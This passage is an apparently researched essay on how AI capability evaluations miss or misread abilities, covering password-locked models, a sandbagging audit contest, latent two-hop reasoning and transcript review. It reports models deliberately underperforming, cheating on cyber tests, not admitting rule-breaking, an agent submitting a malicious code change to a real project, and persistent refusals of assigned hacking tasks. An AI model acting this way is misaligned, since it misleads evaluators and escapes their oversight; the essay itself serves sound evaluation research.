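Bova and colleagues also assume that tests never find a danger that isn't there, so in their model more sensitive testing is always better. Real tests do give false alarms. Suppose evaluators test 100 models, of which two have a dangerous ability. Their test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones, so about 84% of the alarms will be false. If the evaluators require two independent alarms before acting, the share of alarms that are false drops to 38%, but they miss 19% of the dangerous models instead of 10%.

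The N-ray episode in physics shows how people can accept weak signals too easily. Soon after the discovery of X-rays, the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had found another kind of radiation, based on a slight brightening of a spark at the limit of what the eye can detect. Brewer and Lambert recount that about 100 scientists published almost 300 papers on the properties of N-rays. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and reported that Blondlot and his assistant kept seeing the rays after the apparatus could no longer have produced any. X-rays had made new kinds of radiation seem likely, so physicists accepted faint evidence for N-rays.

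A clear false alarm is harder to find in AI. The closest of the seven cases is the warning about emergent capabilities in the 2023 open letter, but only some of the reported jumps turned out to depend on the metric, so "false alarm" would be too strong. Precautions also make it difficult to check whether an alarm was false. If nobody ever uses Claude Opus 4 to make a biological weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been able to help enough.

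How readily evaluators should raise an alarm depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a danger would do 50 times as much harm as taking a needless precaution, and the precaution works, it is worth taking once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Evaluators can act at that point without believing that the dangerous ability exists. If missing the danger would do only four times as much harm, the threshold is 20%.

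That calculation treats each alarm as a separate event, but false alarms also affect how people respond to the next one. If a run of them lowers an audience's starting belief from 20% to 2%, three anomalies will be needed to convince them of the next real danger instead of one.

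## Practices that shorten the delay

Evaluators rarely know how likely their test is to detect an ability, because they don't know what an ordinary model can do. Some researchers have avoided this problem by building models whose abilities they know in advance.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they could enter the password to see a model's full performance, they knew how much of it each method had recovered.

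The main method was fine-tuning on good example answers, many of them from GPT-4. A single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in writing code and solving competition mathematics problems. MMLU exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. On a fourth task, explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning never recovered all of the hidden performance. The researchers had taught the models that skill by reinforcement learning, which probably made the models' explanations better than the examples later used for fine-tuning.

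The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than it did but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw in 2024 from fine-tuning Claude 3 on an earlier Claude's answers to test for weapons-related and hacking skills.

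An evaluator without good examples can still reward the model for correct answers. Doing this recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining mistakes. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were too few correct answers to reward.

Evaluators prefer fine-tuning because they don't have to find the right prompt and may need only a few examples. But the examples must come from the right kind of task. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, even when each had its own password, while training on a task the researchers had never locked had little effect.

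These models are an imperfect stand-in for models whose abilities are naturally hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues added the lock by fine-tuning, which may be easy to undo. When they trained small models with the lock from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples. The method also can't measure what a model would gain from tools, which made a large difference in Project Zero's cyber tests.

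### Two sandbaggers among five models

Hofstätter and colleagues also used password-locked models to test elicitation in 2025. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, turned the exercise into a contest, with researchers from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team trained five versions of a Llama model. Two were sandbagging, which means hiding their ability on some tests. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

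In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals, but it couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, because it flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase it had another 80 hours and could train the models. It classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called all five harmless.

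Prompting failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's real outputs, so their wrong answers looked natural. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But it also raised some of the harmless models' scores, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Fine-tuning is better at revealing what a model can do than at showing whether it was sandbagging. That is enough for many safety decisions, since a developer choosing safeguards mainly needs to know the model's capabilities.

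Two other kinds of training failed. One rewarded the models for not refusing, and the other used examples from tests on which they weren't sandbagging. The second failure agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding about tasks they had never locked. Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on examples from the test itself for now, but they could not estimate how often any method works because they had only one blue team and 10 models, including those in a practice round.

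### A checklist and a security incident

The AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. Evaluators should set a proper baseline, run a pilot study and keep test answers out of any training data. They should also fix gross failures before interpreting a score, and report both the techniques that helped and those that didn't. The institute expects the checklist to make its experiments easier to reproduce and compare, but it doesn't report measuring whether evaluators who use it uncover more of a model's abilities. It could test this by giving the same password-locked models to teams with and without the checklist.

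More thorough elicitation can also be dangerous. In July 2026 AISI ran cyber tests with internet access and without the developers' filters. During one run, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, disabled its staff's access to the most capable models, and spent the following days reviewing what the agents had done.

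### The two-hop curse

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two steps, or hops: the performer is John Lennon, and his spouse is Yoko Ono. Models do this easily if they can write out the first step. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) asked whether models could also answer without writing out either step.

The researchers invented the facts to rule out memorised answers. A model might learn from one training example that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked where Russ's spouse was born. Training also included 450 complete chains of this kind, with the two-step answers, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The test used 243 other chains, for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

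All four models the researchers trained, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy stayed at chance. In the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, correct answers were no more probable than random ones.

Balesni and colleagues called this a complete failure and suggested that it might be a fundamental limit of language models. They also concluded that if models can plan only in writing, people can oversee them by reading what they write, and it would be harder for a model with hidden goals to escape control.

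The researchers later revised the paper and renamed it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. In a new experiment, they invented only the first fact. They trained Llama 3 8B on the fact that Scala was the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. They then asked about Scala without naming it, for example by asking who created Nadia's favourite programming language. The model could have learned this second fact in its original training.

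Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing any reasoning, compared with almost none when both facts were invented. It couldn't have memorized the answers, since no text connects the fictional Nadia with Scala's creator. It had learned only about 65% of the real facts it needed, so its score was a little under a third of the maximum possible.

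The revised paper concludes that language models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning", where "latent" means the reasoning isn't written out. The researchers can't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. In preliminary experiments, neither the number of training passes nor the use of paraphrases accounted for it.

They distinguish spurious successes from spurious failures. In a spurious success, the model gets the right answer without using the ability being tested, for instance because it saw both facts together in training. In a spurious failure, the model has the ability but an artificial test setup prevents the model from showing it. Inventing both facts had protected the first experiment against spurious successes but had apparently caused a spurious failure.

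Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, took another approach to preventing spurious successes. They used real facts but removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United States" only because its training data often mentions that country with her name.

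Newer models do much better on real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of the three-step questions right.

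Adding meaningless filler to the prompt, the numbers from 1 to 300, raised Gemini's two-step accuracy from 46% to 60%. The true figures could be lower, because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, but he notes a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the reasoning text.

These results weaken the reassuring conclusion from 2024, though they don't show that a model can make complex plans silently. According to the revised paper, combining two pieces of trivia differs from the kinds of reasoning that matter most for safety.

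### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a case in which the ability is known to be present, so a test that misses it must be too weak. Balesni and colleagues' first experiments had only a partial control. Letting the models write out their reasoning confirmed that they had learned the facts, but not that the test could detect silent reasoning over separately learned facts. The experiment with one real fact showed that silent reasoning of this kind was possible and that the measurements could detect it.

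Positive controls can also let evaluators estimate a test's detection rate instead of guessing it. Suppose an evaluator hides an ability in 10 models and her test finds it in three. Her estimate is 30%, but with only 10 models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even if the test found the ability in all 10, the true rate could be as low as 69%. The estimate also applies to real models only if their abilities are about as hard to find as the ones she hid.

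A negative control is a case in which the ability or effect is known to be absent. The harmless models were the negative controls in Taylor and colleagues' contest. Without them, a blue team that flagged every model would have had a perfect score. The random-reward run is a negative control for new training methods. Other checks can also rule out alternative explanations for a good score: rewritten test questions can rule out memorisation, repeated runs with different seeds can rule out luck, and a properly tested starting model can rule out a low baseline.

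Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an AISI report on tests for scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. According to the report, many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no hypothesis or control condition.

### Predictions written down in advance

In January 2023 Leo Gao predicted that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. He turned this into a specific question on Manifold, a prediction market, asking whether a model would be able by 2026 to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). When Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

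In a harder version, the models had to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, element 82. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler text and 20% without it, while Opus 4.5 always got it wrong. Greenblatt judged that Gao's prediction had failed on both questions.

He could say so because Gao had named a question and a date. Greenblatt's own expectations about a related task were harder to check. He had thought models would be better than they were at adding up the answers to several separate questions, but he hadn't written down a prediction and could no longer remember exactly what he had expected.

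Even Gao's questions were open to some dispute. Greenblatt thinks the rules probably didn't allow worked examples in the prompt, but without them it was hard to stop Gemini from reasoning. A good prediction therefore needs to specify the prompt and the tools as well as the question.

Written plans also limit how far researchers can reinterpret a disappointing result. The Active Site trial had fixed its main measure in advance, so its headline result remained null even though the model group did better at cell culture.

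Writing down a prediction takes very little effort. These examples show that doing so makes a mistaken expectation easier to recognise, but they don't measure how much sooner anyone changes their mind.

### Reading transcripts

Of these less demanding practices, reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test, has the strongest evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made 10 attempts at each of 71 hacking challenges.

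One model failed to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In these it repeated variations of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" for hundreds of messages, usually as its submitted answer. It submitted answers about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate alone would have made these refusals look like a lack of skill.

Refusals can lower a model's score considerably. If a model succeeds on 35% of all tasks but refuses 30% of them, it succeeds on half of the tasks it attempts. Its ability on the refused tasks remains unknown, since they could be harder or easier than the rest.

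Some other models gave up more gradually. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress, and stopped using their tools. The transcripts don't show how many of these failures a different prompt would have fixed.

Reading every transcript by hand is usually impractical. Many of these transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. If all of them were 10,000 words long, reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 4,260 hours, or more than two working years. The institute's researchers instead read a sample, then searched for particular phrases and used another language model to label messages.

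The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also used a language model to search its old test records for cheating. It found several cases in which agents had obtained leaked solutions or exploited the scoring, and people confirmed each one. Such a scanner can make mistakes, so AISI advises checking a sample of its labels against human judgments.

Transcripts can reveal scores that are too high as well as too low. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with a cheating attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude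 Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

These figures include unsuccessful attempts, and the automated monitor may have missed others. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised them. But it says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Publishing records and repeating tests

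Outsiders can correct a misinterpretation sooner if they have the original records. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore LaMDA's answers because they had them, but nobody outside OpenAI has the company's judgments on the individual SWE-bench Pro tasks.

Publishing has risks, because test questions can leak into training data and some records contain dangerous information. Greenblatt therefore published the program that generates his fact-combining questions but removed the questions, and asked readers not to post them. Taylor and colleagues released their models but only selected transcripts.

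An outside replication helps most when it changes the part of the test that might be wrong. Project Zero changed the setup of Meta's cyber tests, where an exact repeat would have produced the same near-zero scores. A fast reply can still be wrong, as Lawsen's first estimate of token use was.

Opponents can run a joint study in which they agree on a test before either side sees the results. Taylor and colleagues' contest came close to this, with a referee enforcing rules fixed in advance. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was, and it had to support its accusations with understandable evidence. Afterwards, both teams looked for methods that might have worked.

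The two teams had assigned roles rather than rival theories, though, so the contest can't show whether a joint study would settle a real dispute faster. It also took a lot of labour, as the blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models. In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, a prior agreement could at least have removed the impossible River Crossing problems before anyone scored a model on them.

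### Stating the assumptions behind a safety claim

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers who rely on test results to argue that a model is safe should publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts. For an existing model, they identify three assumptions: that the developer has thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have brought out enough of the model's ability.

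Meta's first cyber result shows how this could help. To draw a conclusion about attackers from a score of 0.05, Meta would have had to assume that if a model can't exploit a flaw when it must answer immediately and without tools, it can't do so with tools either. Few reviewers would have accepted that assumption.

The proposal could be very disruptive, because Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop if the assumptions lack good support, and they think many currently lack it. For future models, for example, developers would have to justify the assumption that warning signs will appear well before a dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart argue for a policy but don't measure whether writing down assumptions leads to better or faster decisions.

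*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that a company can complete a checklist without showing how its evidence supports its conclusion. It adds that decision-makers can sometimes act before settling on a single explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI did so when they added biological safeguards in 2025.

Readers of a developer's system card need the details behind its assumptions. Anthropic's 2026 card for Mythos Preview describes screens for memorised code, which help readers judge whether a score is too high. To judge whether a score is too low, they need to know the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools, the refusal rate and whether performance was still improving at the limit.

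AISI's 2026 reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models give some of this information, including token limits and whether performance was still improving. If a developer publishes only a success rate, readers cannot tell whether a low rate is due to the model's limitations or an inadequate test.

### Models that recognise tests

Most of these practices assume that a model isn't trying to mislead its evaluators. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which leading models recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently, and other work in which models lowered their performance to match a weaker system. If a model underperformed to hide a dangerous ability, repeating the test would only reproduce the false null result.

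Asking the model isn't a reliable check. In AISI's July 2026 study, models didn't consistently admit to breaking the rules, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often broke rules without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway. AISI doesn't assume the models meant to deceive anyone. The study was about cheating to succeed, not failing on purpose, but evaluators who rely on a model's own statements to catch deliberate underperformance would face the same problem.

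Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a model that sandbags (deliberately underperforms) on only a few tasks may stand out, because its scores on them won't fit its general level of skill. If it sandbags on many tasks, ordinary training is more likely to remove the behaviour. But researchers can notice an unexpectedly low score only if they know roughly what to expect, and for new abilities they may not.

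How much elicitation is enough also depends on the threat. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that when the concern is human misuse, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at finding a model's abilities. That may be feasible against amateurs, but much less so against a well-resourced government. When the concern is that a model might act on its own, evaluators have to find any ability the model itself could use, and they have no human standard to compare themselves with.

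Fine-tuning is the best countermeasure that researchers have tested, but most of its successes have been on models with simple password locks. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that reasons about how to hide its abilities might resist training, although its reasoning could also reveal that it is hiding them. Fine-tuning on examples also requires correct answers, which nobody can supply for a kind of software flaw that no human has discovered. Evaluators could reward successful attempts instead, but this only works if the model succeeds at least once during training.
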